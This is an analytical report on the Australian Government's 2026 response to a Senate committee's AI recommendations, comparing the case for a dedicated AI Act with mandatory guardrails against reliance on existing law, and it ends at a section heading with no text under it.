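# The Australian Government's response to the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence

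## What the committee recommended and what the government replied

On 1 April 2026 the Australian Government tabled its response to the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence. The committee had spent eight months of 2024 studying how Australians use artificial intelligence (AI), what harm it could do them and how the law should deal with it. Its final report, in November 2024, made 13 recommendations. The most far-reaching was for a new economy-wide law on high-risk uses of AI, meaning those that could seriously harm people, groups or society. In September 2024 the government had proposed rules of that kind, called mandatory guardrails, but by the time it replied to the committee it had decided to rely on existing law. In November 2026 it changed course again and announced legal duties for the companies that build the most advanced models.

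The Australian Government (2026) replied after about 16 months and did not say whether it accepted any of the 13 recommendations. The response has seven themed parts, each headed by a list of recommendations, but it does not show which statements address which recommendation. It uses the word "accepted" only for recommendations from a different inquiry, the Robodebt Royal Commission. The terms "guardrails", "high-risk" and "dedicated legislation" do not appear, and the response does not mention that the government itself had proposed such a law in September 2024.

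### The committee and the duty to reply

A Senate select committee is a small group of senators appointed to investigate one subject, and it ceases to exist once it presents its final report. According to the Australian Senate's *No. 4*, a short guide to its committees, these committees can summon witnesses and demand documents, but their job is to investigate and give advice. The government does not have to follow that advice.

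In March 1973, the Senate resolved that governments should respond to committee reports within three months, a requirement that still applies. *Navigate Senate Committees*, the Australian Senate's history of the committee system, says only one response met those terms in the following five years. The 2024 committee's reporting date was 26 November 2024, so the government's reply was due in late February 2025. It came 13 months late.

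Gill (2023), writing for the Parliamentary Library, found that successive governments regularly miss the deadline, that one report from 2002 still had no response, and that governments seem to face no consequences for failing to reply. The format of this response is more unusual than its lateness. Gill says a response usually gives each recommendation one sentence, in which the government supports it, agrees in part or in principle, notes it or declines to support it, so any refusal is on the record. This response does not follow that practice. There may be an innocent reason, since the government had released its National AI Plan four months earlier and much of the response restates that plan. Still, the format meant ministers did not have to say no to the committee's first recommendation or explain why.

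The committee had six members. Tony Sheldon, the chair, and Lisa Darmanin, who replaced Fatima Payman in July 2024, were from the governing Labor Party. David Shoebridge of the Greens was deputy chair. James McGrath and Linda Reynolds were from the Coalition, the conservative opposition (the final report's membership page wrongly lists Reynolds as Labor), and David Pocock was an independent. *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, 2024) records 245 public submissions and six days of hearings. The Senate extended the committee's deadline from September to November so that members could see whether AI affected the United States election.

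McGrath and Reynolds dissented, holding that an AI Act should come only as "a last resort", but the only recommendation they flatly opposed was the one on AI and rights at work. They supported consultation on workplace rules and on pay for creators, and a coordinated approach to infrastructure. They would also have applied work health and safety law to AI where the risks were "legitimate". They called the government's record on AI policy "a disgrace", saying it had done nothing.

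The Greens and Pocock wanted stronger action. Shoebridge found it "a little disappointing" that the report had no overarching strategy, and thought its focus on high-risk AI meant that everyday uses weren't properly considered. Pocock backed all 13 recommendations and wanted a guardrails bill in the next sitting period. So none of the six senators argued for leaving the law as it was, and a government senator chaired the committee that called for a new one.

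### The 13 recommendations and the replies

The government gave no verdicts, so any sorting of its replies has to go by what it had done or promised by April 2026. On that test, work was under way that met six of the recommendations at least in part. Three more were still in consultation, and the government had passed over the remaining four in favour of another approach. Condensed from the wording in the Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024), the requests and replies were these:

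| Recommendation | Part of the response | The government's reply | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pass a dedicated law for the whole economy on high-risk uses of AI | 3 | Existing laws remain the foundation | Passed over |
| 2. Define high-risk AI by principles, with an open-ended list of examples | 3 | No definition | Passed over |
| 3. Put general-purpose AI models (such as those behind ChatGPT, which have many possible uses) on that list | 3 | No list; a new AI Safety Institute will test the most advanced models | Passed over |
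| 4. Keep increasing support for Australian AI capability | 2 | Existing grants and programs, plus a new "AI Accelerator" funding round | Partly under way |
| 5. Count AI that affects people's rights at work as high-risk | 3, 4 | No definition; reviews of workplace law | Passed over |
| 6. Apply work health and safety law to the risks of AI | 3, 4 | A review of the model safety laws is considering AI | In consultation |
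| 7. Consult workers, employers and their organisations on further rules | 3, 4 | Talks with business and unions continue | Under way |
| 8. Keep consulting creators and rights holders | 4, 5 | Consultation continues | Under way |
| 9. Make developers disclose the copyrighted works they train on, and license and pay for them | 4, 5 | Licensing under study; nothing on disclosure | In consultation, except disclosure |
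| 10. Consult urgently on paying creators for AI outputs based on their work | 4, 5 | Consultation on licensing and enforcement; no payment scheme for outputs | In consultation |
| 11. Carry out the Privacy Act review's proposals on automated decisions | 6 | Disclosure in privacy policies from 10 December 2026; right to an explanation still under consideration | Partly under way |
| 12. Create a legal framework for automated decisions in government services, and a body to monitor them | 3, 6 | Framework in development; no monitoring body | Partly under way |
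| 13. Coordinate the growth of AI infrastructure in the national interest | 1, 2 | Voluntary principles for data centres | Partly under way |

Progress is clearest on automated decision-making, where computer systems make official decisions or help officials make them. Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme, pursued welfare recipients for debts many of them did not owe. The royal commission into the scheme called for one consistent legal framework for automation in government services. It wanted people to have a clear path to review and explanations in plain language, independent experts to be able to examine the algorithms, and a body to monitor the decisions. The government accepted these recommendations, and by April 2026 the Attorney-General's Department had taken public submissions and was developing the framework.

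The formal response does not mention the monitoring body that the 2024 Senate committee expressly asked for. The omission matters because the same department told the committee in August 2024 that it had not yet comprehensively audited how far federal agencies automate their decisions.

The government has delivered the easier half of the privacy reforms on automated decisions. From 10 December 2026, organisations under the Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies which kinds of decisions affecting people's rights or interests they substantially automate, and which kinds of personal information they use to make them. People will learn from these policies that a computer may make certain decisions, but not how it reached a decision about them. Proposal 19.3 of the Privacy Act review was meant to fill that gap by giving people a right to request meaningful information about how significant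 automated decisions are made. When the committee endorsed the proposal in 2024, it noted that the Attorney-General had already agreed to it. The government's support seems to have weakened since then. In April 2026 it was still "considering" the proposal and tied it to the framework for government services, which leaves unclear whether the right would cover decisions by banks or employers.

The committee asked only for consultation in recommendations 7 and 8, so continued consultation meets them. It is harder to judge whether the government has met recommendation 4, in which the committee wanted support for Australian AI to keep increasing, with a focus on existing strengths and First Nations perspectives. The government listed $362 million in research grants, $1 billion for critical technologies (of which AI is only one) and various smaller programs, but it gave no total that would show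 whether support had grown.

The government's reply on infrastructure raises much the same doubt. The committee had heard estimates that data centres already accounted for about 5 per cent of Australia's energy use and could reach 8 to 15 per cent by 2030. The government replied that it was drawing up principles with the states and territories to steer investment, and was exploring ways to coordinate approvals for projects that fit them. The committee had asked for such coordination, but the principles are voluntary, and Shoebridge had wanted new building standards for data centres and benchmarks for their energy and water use.

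The government was still consulting on workplace law. Australian work health and safety law requires employers to identify and reduce risks and consult their staff, and it allows workers to stop work if they face serious and imminent danger. The committee thought these rules would suit AI well, for example when software monitors staff or sets their rosters. Unions, workplace lawyers and local AI vendors had told it the same. The government replied that Safe Work Australia, the national policy body, had received submissions on AI in a review of the model safety laws, and that any recommendations would go to ministers. It also pointed to a parliamentary inquiry into minimum employment standards and a statutory review of recent workplace legislation.

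The government justified waiting partly by citing an analysis by Jobs and Skills Australia, which estimated that only 4 per cent of the workforce was in occupations highly exposed to automation and expected the largest effects on employment to be at least a decade away. The analysis is weak support for waiting because it was based on the capabilities of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and which newer systems had far surpassed by the time the government replied.

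The committee used its strongest language on copyright, accusing multinational technology companies of the "unprecedented theft" of creative work to train their models. Google, Amazon and Meta had argued that using Australian content served the greater good because it got Australian culture into the models' outputs, an argument the committee called "farcical". The government gave creators one thing of value by ruling out a text and data mining exception, which would have let developers copy protected works for training without permission. According to the Copyright Agency's *Government response to Senate Adopting AI inquiry* (2026), a copyright group for schools and technical colleges had also wanted looser rules, telling the inquiry that Australian law was stricter than American law and was holding back AI development. The agency, which represents rights holders, had replied that developers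 could lawfully license a vast range of content.

The government was also weighing feedback from its copyright reference group on licensing, on how copyright law applies to material made with AI, and on cheaper enforcement, possibly through a small claims forum. None of this addresses the committee's finding behind recommendation 9, that creators struggle to pursue compensation because developers do not disclose what they train on. The government said nothing about disclosure, and a small claims forum is of little use to an illustrator who cannot find out whether anyone copied their work.

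Of the remaining recommendations, 2, 3 and 5 depend on recommendation 1, because they define "high-risk" AI, a term that only the new law would have used. The committee wanted a broad definition. The government's 2024 proposal treated software that fills in payroll details from attendance records as unlikely to be high-risk, and the committee objected that a payroll error can seriously damage a worker's rights and economic security. The formal response no longer needed a definition, because instead of a new law the government said it would "build on Australia's robust existing legal and regulatory frameworks", including privacy, consumer, workplace and anti-discrimination law.

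In January 2024 the industry department had taken a different view, writing that "existing laws do not adequately prevent AI-facilitated harms before they occur". The Coalition senators quoted this passage against the government. The formal response does not explain what had changed. It promises narrower measures, such as a digital duty of care for online platforms and limits on access to "nudify" apps, and undertakes to consider "where further action will be needed", so "passed over" is more accurate than "rejected". Pocock had more success with a separate request for a national AI safety centre. The government committed $29.8 million over four years to the AI Safety Institute, which will not be a regulator.

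### Elections

In October 2024, the committee had also issued an interim report on elections, with five recommendations. The committee wanted voluntary codes for labelling AI-generated content before the next federal election, a review of possible laws against political deepfakes (convincing fake images, video or audio of real people), consistency between any such laws and the planned guardrails, guardrails for AI in electoral settings, and better public understanding of AI. The government pointed to a 2024 bill that would have required labels on digitally altered electoral material, voter education by the Australian Electoral Commission, and a coming media literacy strategy. It put off any change to electoral law until a parliamentary committee had finished its inquiry into the 2025 election. The government's electoral integrity taskforce had found that AI did not interfere with the running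 of that election and probably did not affect trust in the result, which makes the matter somewhat less urgent.

### Main dates

- 17 January 2024: the government issues an interim response to its own consultation on AI and promises guardrails for high-risk settings.
- 26 March 2024: the Senate sets up the 2024 Senate committee.
- September 2024: the government proposes mandatory guardrails and publishes the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, a set of similar guardrails that organisations may follow by choice.
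- 10 October 2024: the committee tables its interim report on elections.
- November 2024: the committee makes its 13 recommendations.
- 2 December 2025: the government releases the National AI Plan, which relies on existing law.
- 1 April 2026: the government tables its formal response.
- July 2026: the Prime Minister promises binding Australian Standards for AI, with legislation planned for early 2027.
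- August 2026: both houses appoint the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence (the 2026 joint committee).
- November 2026: the government announces legal duties on frontier AI companies, the developers of the most advanced models. The 2026 joint committee delivers a report with more than 40 recommendations, by the count in Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

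## The case for a dedicated AI Act with mandatory guardrails

Ed Husic, then the industry minister, said in January 2024 that Australians valued AI "but they want to see the risks identified and tackled", as iTnews' *Gov considers mandatory guardrails for AI* reported. In September his department, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, published *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), a proposals paper that defined high-risk AI, listed the ten mandatory guardrails and compared three ways of making them law. *Australian Government proposes ‘Mandatory Guardrails’ for High-Risk AI* (2024), by the automated decision-making research centre ADM+S, credited a temporary AI Expert Group with leading work on the proposals. Three of the centre's professors sat on that group. Husic said the government would legislate "as soon as we can", according to TechRepublic's *Australia Proposes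 Mandatory Guardrails for AI*.

Husic's paper left the choice between the three options open. The committee majority chose a dedicated AI Act, as did several unions, consumer groups and academic bodies. They recognised that privacy, consumer and anti-discrimination laws already applied to AI, and the guardrails would have added to those laws without replacing any. But they argued that existing law mostly acts after someone has suffered harm, divides responsibility among many regulators, and places few duties on the companies that build AI.

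### Where existing law falls short

One flawed AI system can affect people in several industries before any of them gets to court. The department therefore wanted rules that applied before release, and did not want to wait for "lengthy, often costly, litigation to shift industry practice". It pointed out that medicines and medical devices in Australia must already meet safety requirements before anyone can sell them.

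The division among regulators matters because AI products are used across industries. Banks have many obligations that affect their use of AI, but those obligations may not apply when another industry uses the same software. Penalties and thresholds for action also differ between laws, and it is sometimes unclear which regulator should act.

The argument about developers seems the strongest of the three. Many Australian laws put duties on the business that uses an AI system (the deployer). The deployer often cannot see how the developer trained the underlying model and has little power to change the model. It can stop using a biased model, but usually only the developer can find out why the model is biased and fix it.

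Submissions to an earlier consultation, in 2023, had identified more specific gaps, which the department adopted:

- Legislators wrote many laws on the assumption that people take actions and make decisions, so responsibility is unclear when an AI system does so.
- People harmed by AI, and the regulators who might help them, often lack the information to show that harm occurred.
- Governments and independent experts have no clear way to examine how developers train their models.
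- Some people with a good claim have no direct remedy, or cannot meet the burden of proof.

The department supported this with examples of harm. In a 2019 study, a facial recognition system falsely matched African American faces up to 100 times more often than Caucasian ones. An AI-driven oximeter overestimated blood oxygen in patients with darker skin, who then received too little treatment. These cases show that AI can do serious harm, but they are weaker evidence of a gap in Australian law, which already prohibits racial discrimination and regulates medical devices before sale.

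The department's account also includes existing law that prevents harm. Since March 2024, an enforceable code under the Online Safety Act has required search engines to take steps against AI-generated child abuse and terrorist material. Supporters of an AI Act could reply that this was possible only because Parliament had already given the online safety regulator the power to register such codes, and that most regulators have no comparable power.

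### What would count as high-risk

The department proposed two categories. The first covers AI whose uses are known or foreseeable. An organisation would assess each use against six principles, five of which describe kinds of harm:

- harm to a person's human rights
- harm to a person's physical or mental health or safety
- adverse legal effects, defamation or similarly significant effects on a person
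- harm to groups of people, or to the collective rights of cultural groups
- harm to the economy, society, the environment or the rule of law.

The sixth principle covers how severe and widespread the harm would be, and is meant to exclude minor risks. Because Australia has no federal charter of human rights, the first principle refers to international treaties as well as domestic law.

The second category covers general-purpose AI models, which people can use in ways nobody planned. The department reasoned that by the time a particular danger from such a model is foreseeable, it may be too late to prevent. In 2024 the department said that AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, had abilities that were limited or at an early stage. Agents have since become far more capable, which strengthens this part of the case.

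The boundary of the second category was never settled. The department said the category was only for "advanced, highly-capable" models, then proposed to apply the guardrails to all general-purpose models. It asked whether a technical threshold would be better, such as 10^25 or 10^26 training calculations. Canada's draft law covered every general-purpose model, while the European Union (EU) had basic duties for all of them and further duties for those that posed "systemic risk".

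### The ten guardrails

A developer, in the paper's terms, is anyone who designs, builds, trains, adapts or combines AI models. A deployer is anyone who supplies or uses an AI system to provide a product or service. Each would have had duties under nearly every guardrail:

| Guardrail | Developer's duty | Deployer's duty |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | Publish who is responsible, how the organisation will comply and what training staff receive | Publish who oversees the system in use |
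| 2. Risk management | Identify and reduce risks, including those built into a general-purpose model | Follow the developer's instructions, manage the risks of the particular use and watch for new ones |
| 3. Data and security | Check the quality of training data, record where it came from and store it securely | Check and protect any data added to the model |
| 4. Testing | Test before release and keep improving the system; probe general-purpose models for dangerous capabilities | Monitor the system for new risks |
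| 5. Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand it and intervene | Give the people in charge the skills to interpret its output |
| 6. Informing people | Build in ways to label AI-generated content, where feasible | Tell people when AI makes decisions about them or is talking to them; make best efforts to label content |
| 7. Challenging outcomes | None listed | Set up an internal complaints process |
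| 8. Sharing information | Tell deployers what the system can do, its limits and its risks | Report incidents and new risks to the developer |
| 9. Records | Document data, design, training and testing | Keep records of how the system is used |
| 10. Conformity assessment | Show that the system meets the guardrails before anyone deploys it | Possibly repeat the assessment after retraining or a major change |

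The split between developers and deployers depends on how much control each has over the model. A developer that runs its model remotely and sells access keeps most of the control, but if it releases the model for anyone to download, deployers can alter it themselves. A deployer that alters a model enough might legally become a developer, and the department asked for advice on how much alteration should count.

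Some of the detailed requirements would have gone well beyond ordinary good practice. Organisations would have had to disclose their data sources, which is directly relevant to the committee's complaint that creators cannot find out whether developers used their work. Anyone training a large, state-of-the-art model with potentially dangerous capabilities would have had to tell the government about the training run.

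The scheme relied heavily on the tenth guardrail, which required proof of compliance before release. The department suggested that developers, independent assessors or government bodies could do the assessing, but did not choose between them. An Act that let developers certify their own models would be much weaker than one that required outside assessment, and much of the protection that supporters expected therefore depended on this choice.

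### The voluntary standard

The government issued the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) alongside the proposals paper. It sets out ten voluntary guardrails for all organisations, whatever their level of risk. The first nine closely match the proposed mandatory guardrails. The tenth is to consult affected people throughout the life of the AI system, with attention to safety, diversity, inclusion and fairness. It replaces the conformity assessment required in the mandatory set. The standard still helps organisations prepare for that assessment, though less directly, by improving their testing, transparency and records.

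The department said the standard set expectations for future legislation. A business that had already listed its AI systems, put someone in charge of them and kept test results would have had less to do once the duties became binding. The first version was mainly for deployers, who make up most of the Australian businesses that use AI and had asked for the most help. It included purchasing advice so that they could use contracts to get their suppliers to follow the guardrails. The next version was to give developers fuller guidance.

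Swinburne University of Technology (2024) wanted consultation with affected people to be compulsory too. In the proposals paper, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources had called such engagement "critical" to making the mandatory guardrails work, yet it did not include it among the ten guardrails. The binding rules never followed, and in October 2025 the department published simpler guidance to replace the standard.

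### Three ways to make the guardrails law

Under Option 1, the government would amend existing laws one sector at a time. Businesses and regulators already know those laws, and the government could learn as it went. But the department expected guardrails to differ between regulators, and some regulators to delay the work because they lacked money or expertise. The government could introduce rules that apply before an AI system's release only where a sector's law already allowed them.

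Option 2 was a framework law. It would define high-risk AI and the guardrails once, but nobody could enforce the guardrails until Parliament amended other laws to refer to them. Existing regulators would then apply them using their existing powers and penalties. The definitions would be consistent, but developers could still avoid the guardrails where the amended laws did not cover them.

Option 3, the dedicated AI Act, would contain its own definitions, duties and penalties. An independent regulator, either a new body or an existing one with more powers, would enforce it. Only this option was sure to reach developers in every sector. Its main drawback was duplication of existing laws, which the department proposed to limit by letting a sector's own law take precedence wherever it was at least as strict. For instance, software already regulated as a medical device might be exempt.

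The committee explained why it chose Option 3 in chapter 2 of its final report, the Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*. It rejected Option 1 because separate reforms would leave gaps and inconsistencies, and some rights would "fall through the cracks" while the government attended to others. Parliament would also have to keep updating many laws as the technology changed. The committee accepted that an AI Act might duplicate existing rules, but thought the gains in coordination, coverage and efficiency would outweigh this. It still expected changes to particular laws, such as those on work safety.

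These are good reasons to prefer an Act to Option 1, but they give little reason to prefer it to Option 2, the framework law. The committee saw merit in both a framework law and an AI Act, then argued for a "whole-of-economy approach", a description the department had applied to both. The department gave a better argument for the Act, which is that a framework law can go no further than the laws it amends, so it might not cover developers.

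The committee also wanted Australia to keep in step with the EU, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. This was a weaker reason than it seemed because, although the EU's AI Act had taken effect in August 2024, Canada's was still a bill and the British government had only announced that it would legislate for the most powerful models.

### Why the committee named large language models

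The committee wanted general-purpose models treated as high-risk largely because of its dealings with Amazon, Google and Meta. When it gave Google a list of 28 products and asked which had supplied user data for training, Google answered that it used only publicly available data and referred to its privacy policy. Meta confirmed that it had trained on public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007, but did not say whether it had used private messages from Messenger or WhatsApp. Amazon said it did not disclose specific sources.

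The Parliament of Australia chapter also cites a Stanford University index that scored models on 100 indicators of transparency. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 49, Google's Gemini 47 and Amazon's Titan 41. Developers were most secretive about data, including whether they had trained on copyrighted or personal information.

The committee also cited the companies' market power, their use of copyrighted and personal material without permission, and the models' wide range of possible uses. It thought naming these models in the Act would hold their developers to higher standards of testing and openness. Some companies had objected to the cost of complying, and the committee replied that a firm able to build such a model could afford to comply.

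The evidence on secrecy supports disclosure duties well, but it is weaker evidence that every general-purpose model is dangerous. None of the guardrails deals with market power. The answer on cost holds for Google but is too broad, because the proposed definition covers any model that people can use or adapt for a variety of purposes, and a small Australian firm could release such a model.

### The consultation and public opinion

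The consultation on the proposals paper ran from 5 September to 4 October 2024. On its *Published responses* page, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources reports more than 300 submissions but does not say how many favoured each option. In *Taking responsibility*, Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis (2024) counted 275 submissions that the government had published by 17 October.

*Time-Consuming and Costly* (Swan, 2024) gives the best account of the divisions over a dedicated AI Act. Husic reported overwhelming support for action on high-risk AI but disagreement about what form it should take. Human rights organisations, media companies and many academic institutions wanted an AI Act like the EU's, while the four big banks and technology companies such as Atlassian did not. The Tech Council, an industry group, warned that a new regulator would be slow and expensive to set up and would isolate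 expertise in one part of government.

Supporters of the Act wanted different things from it. The journalists' and performers' union, the MEAA, said generative AI was already being used to steal its members' work, and only an economy-wide Act would make AI safe and responsible. In *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024), ACCAN, which represents communications consumers, asked for a well-funded independent regulator. Per Capita's *Submission to the proposal for mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024) called for an AI Commissioner, and the consumer group CHOICE wanted guardrails throughout the supply chain.

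Scientists and other academics joined them. The Australian Academy of Science's *AI guardrails in high-risk settings* (2024) backed Option 3 outright. In *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), thirteen academics, including Angus and Bailo, agreed with the government that neither the laws nor the systems for enforcing them were fit for purpose. People worried about extreme risks had another reason to welcome the plan. *Mandatory Guardrails*, a commentary on one of the submissions, praised the department for acknowledging that AI could cause catastrophic harm, including through weapons. After the committee reported, the Finance Sector Union endorsed its call for dedicated legislation, according to FST Media's *FSU backs Senate Committee’s key AI enforcement recommendations*.

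Submissions come from people and organisations with a stake in the outcome, so even an exact count would not measure public opinion. Supporting guardrails also did not always mean supporting an AI Act. The Australian Human Rights Commission told the department that mandatory guardrails were urgent, but its Human Rights Commissioner, Lorraine Finlay, had told the committee to start with existing laws, adapt them where necessary and regulate specifically for any gaps. The public broadcaster SBS also doubted that Australia needed a separate Act. The committee understated the breadth of support for adapting existing law when it attributed that case particularly to "the big tech companies".

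Surveys come closer to measuring what the public wants. The department cited a University of Queensland survey, published in March 2024, as evidence that Australians expect government to keep AI safe. Good Ancestors Policy, an advocacy group, told the committee that compulsory audits of AI before release were the second most popular priority in the same survey.

A survey like this can show that people are worried and what they would like done, but not that existing law fails, since few respondents will know what product safety or discrimination law already requires. Public support for audits also does not settle which law should require them. The Kingston AI Group, which also wanted audits, proposed a flexible auditing body instead of a fixed set of legal requirements.

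The department also claimed that low public trust was slowing the adoption of AI, and that regulation would speed up adoption. Surveys can show how much people trust AI, but not whether an Act would change that. Better evidence would come from comparing trust and adoption before and after a country brought in such a law, or between similar countries with and without one.

### Is "high-risk" too vague?

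Critics feared that the definition would leave businesses unsure what it covered, or would include ordinary software. In its *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI*, the Reserve Bank of Australia did not favour any of the options but asked for clarity on what counted as high-risk and general-purpose AI.

The department answered that principles would be less likely than a fixed list to catch harmless uses, and could adapt to new technology. In its examples, software that decides whether a job applicant is suitable would be high-risk, a rostering system that ignored workers' caring duties could be, and unlocking a phone with one's face would not necessarily be. The department also considered exemptions like the EU's, which cover narrow procedural tasks and work that prepares for a human assessment.

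The committee recommended defining high-risk AI uses through principles and an open-ended list of examples. It thought principles alone would create uncertainty and a list alone would miss new dangers. The Law Council supported this approach, as did the Tech Council, which opposed an AI Act.

For ordinary software, that combination of principles and a list is a reasonable answer if the list is detailed enough, but the principles alone are not. Even the department could say only that a rostering system might be high-risk, and employers would have had to decide whether theirs was. The sixth principle is also circular, because an organisation could consider how well its own safeguards work when judging severity, and so might decide that they exempt it from the law that would have required them.

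Neither answer is enough for general-purpose models. The committee's list of high-risk uses would include the models themselves, which are not uses, and the department's plan would cover all of them. Read literally, that could cover a small shop that uses a chatbot to answer customers' questions. The department recognised the problem and asked whether lighter duties should apply to some models, but never answered the question. A capability threshold would exempt the shop, and the duties announced in November 2026 are similarly narrow, applying only to frontier AI companies. But limiting the whole law in that way would also exclude much of what the Act's supporters most wanted to regulate, such as simple programs that wrongly reject job applicants.

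## The case for relying on existing law

Tim Ayres replaced Husic as industry minister in May 2025 and launched the National AI Plan on 2 December. In his *Ministerial Address to the Lowy Institute* that day, he confirmed that the plan did not include a single Act to regulate AI. He mainly wanted each regulator to know what it was responsible for. Others had already argued against such an Act for different reasons. The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, wanted proof of a gap in existing law before Parliament made a new law (*Harnessing data and digital technology*, 2025). The Coalition senators who dissented in 2024 were worried about productivity, and many businesses wanted an end to uncertainty about the rules.

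### How the plan deals with harm

In the plan's chapter on harm, *Keep Australians safe*, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources keeps established laws as "the foundation" for dealing with the risks of AI. Most of these laws are technology-neutral, meaning they apply to conduct whatever tool someone uses. Each regulator looks for harm in its own field and reports any gaps in the law to the new AI Safety Institute. The government then changes the law.

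Parliament had already closed one gap this way in 2024, when it criminalised sharing sexual images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or fake. The Productivity Commission approved of this law because it targets the act of sharing, so it will still apply if people start making such images with other technology.

Other gaps remain. Treasury reviewed consumer law and found that it protects people who buy AI products as well as it protects other consumers, but that terms such as "manufacturer" might need clarifying. The medicines regulator found similar problems in its Act. The government promised to make the consumer law changes "when appropriate" but gave no date.

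The government may not have abandoned the guardrails for good. Dogan Kosterit (2026), in *From proposed mandatory guardrails to the National AI Plan*, quotes its decision not to proceed "at this time", which followed industry warnings about productivity and innovation. In the plan, the government says it "will not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation is needed.

The conditions for its return are harder to identify. In *Doorstop to announce the National Artificial Intelligence Plan, Sydney*, a journalist asked Ayres what the threshold for intervention would be. He replied that agencies would monitor developments and the government would "crack down hard when it's required". He did not give a threshold, which makes it hard to tell whether the approach is failing.

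### Ayres's reasons

Ayres rejected a single Act. He said a "set and forget" law might not keep Australians safe while the technology was changing daily, and that a catch-all law risked "doubling up on rules" and could make agencies less effective and less accountable.

Parliament can amend an AI Act as easily as a privacy Act, so the "set and forget" objection is weak. Duplication is a more serious problem, though Husic's department had proposed a way to limit it.

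Accountability is Ayres's best argument. If a bank's software treats customers unfairly, a financial regulator and a separate AI regulator could each leave the problem to the other. Under the plan, the existing regulator can't excuse inaction by saying the problem belongs to an AI regulator.

Critics replied that responsibility is already unclear. Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026), in *Australia’s official plan for AI safety*, counted at least 21 mandatory or near-mandatory state and federal policies on the use of AI in government alone. They added that because AI systems are complex and partly autonomous, it is hard to say who is liable when one causes harm. The Lowy Institute's *Australia bets old laws manage new AI risks* called the plan a "structural gamble" because Ayres had not explained how he would manage risks that affect privacy, competition, employment and national security all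 at once.

The government answers that the AI Safety Institute will share information among regulators and help them respond together. At a Senate hearing, Pocock asked why the institute's funding was modest compared with its British and Canadian counterparts' funding. According to the Shepparton News, Ayres defended the institute, saying it would have comparable features.

### The Coalition and industry

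In their *Dissenting report*, Senators McGrath and Reynolds argued that an AI Act would "invariably infringe on private sector productivity" when productivity was barely growing. They would accept an Act only for gaps that amendments to existing law could not fill. They also took a narrower view of harm than the unions did, and disagreed with a submission that called the monitoring of workers' keystrokes and emails "dehumanising".

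The senators complained that the government had done nothing about AI, but they also opposed a new Act. These positions are consistent only if ministers could have amended existing laws quickly, and the senators did not say which amendments they wanted. The Coalition also did not welcome the plan when it was released. O'Brien, Hawke and Kennedy (2025) said in *Tim Ayres' Early Christmas Present for the Unions* that it had been written "by unions, for unions".

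Businesses complained more about uncertainty. The Australian Information Industry Association told the Productivity Commission that unfinished legislation had created a "wait-and-see" effect and was discouraging investment. The accounting software company MYOB wanted to know when the government might introduce the guardrails and who in the supply chain would carry the legal risk. Montu, a healthcare company, worried about regulatory overreach but added that having no clear regulation "creates risks of its own".

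These complaints are evidence against leaving the question open, but a finished AI Act would also have settled it. The commission replied that any new law creates uncertainty until courts have tested it. But as Bello y Villarino and Fraser point out, courts have heard almost no test cases on how negligence, discrimination or consumer law applies to AI, so existing law is uncertain too.

Several large companies, including Telstra, Microsoft and the Commonwealth Bank, said they already followed practices similar to the guardrails. Their extra costs under an Act would have come mostly from proving that they followed these practices. A small firm with no formal risk procedures would have had to create them.

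### Finding the gaps first

The commission's interim report of August 2025 recommended that the government pause all work on the mandatory guardrails (Allens, *Harnessing AI and data through a new regulatory blueprint*, 2025). Its final report came out eight days after the National AI Plan and welcomed the change of direction. It recommended AI-specific law only as "a last resort", and named the guardrails and the EU's AI Act as examples of such law.

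The commission wanted each agency to review its own laws before anyone wrote new ones. An agency would ask how people use AI in its field, how much this adds to the risk of harm, and whether existing law already covers that risk. The remedy would depend on the kind of gap it found:

- If AI creates a new harm, or makes a rare one common, Parliament could prohibit the harm itself, as it did with sexual deepfakes.
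- If a law may not apply to AI, Parliament could clarify its definitions.
- If AI makes an existing offence such as fraud much more common, regulators may need more money or courts heavier penalties.
- If AI makes it hard to establish who is liable, the answer will vary from one law to another.

An AI-specific law would follow only where neither amending existing laws nor passing a new technology-neutral law could address the harm. The Productivity Commission thought laws about one technology leave loopholes for people who cause the same harm by other means, and discourage businesses from using a new technology even when it is no more dangerous than the old one.

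The commission allowed for exceptions. Imported cars must meet Australian design rules before anyone may drive them, because punishing people after a crash is not enough. Supporters of an AI Act make the same argument when they compare AI with medicines. Both sides therefore accept that some products need checks before release, but they disagree about whether high-risk AI is one of them and who has to prove it.

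The commission had three objections to the guardrails. It said they ignored the role of existing law, which is unfair because the proposal discussed at length how the guardrails would fit with existing law. It also said they might treat common tools such as ChatGPT as inherently high-risk, a problem the department never resolved. Finally, it said they regulated processes such as testing and record-keeping instead of outcomes, so they would not directly prevent harm.

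Supporters of the guardrails objected to the wait. The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney (HTI, 2025) wanted proactive regulation and suggested a quick review of the gaps while work on the guardrails continued. The commission replied that the government would then be designing the guardrails without knowing the reviews' findings. That is a good reason to finish the reviews before settling the details of the guardrails, but a weaker reason to stop work on them altogether. The commission wanted reviews of most areas of civil and criminal law, and in December 2025 it listed only three as complete: those by Treasury, the health department and the medicines regulator.

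The commission cited the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, as evidence that regulation can harm the economy. Studies found that after the law took effect, technology venture investment in Europe fell by 24 per cent relative to the United States, and the number of new apps entering the global market halved. The commission cautioned that most of this evidence is short-term. The comparison with the guardrails is also loose, because the EU law applies to nearly every business that handles personal data, while the guardrails were for high-risk AI.

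The commission also found no international consensus for Australia to follow. As of December 2025, places with broad AI laws produced about 35 per cent of the economic output of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, while places that had passed no AI-specific law produced 49 per cent.

### What the $116 billion measures

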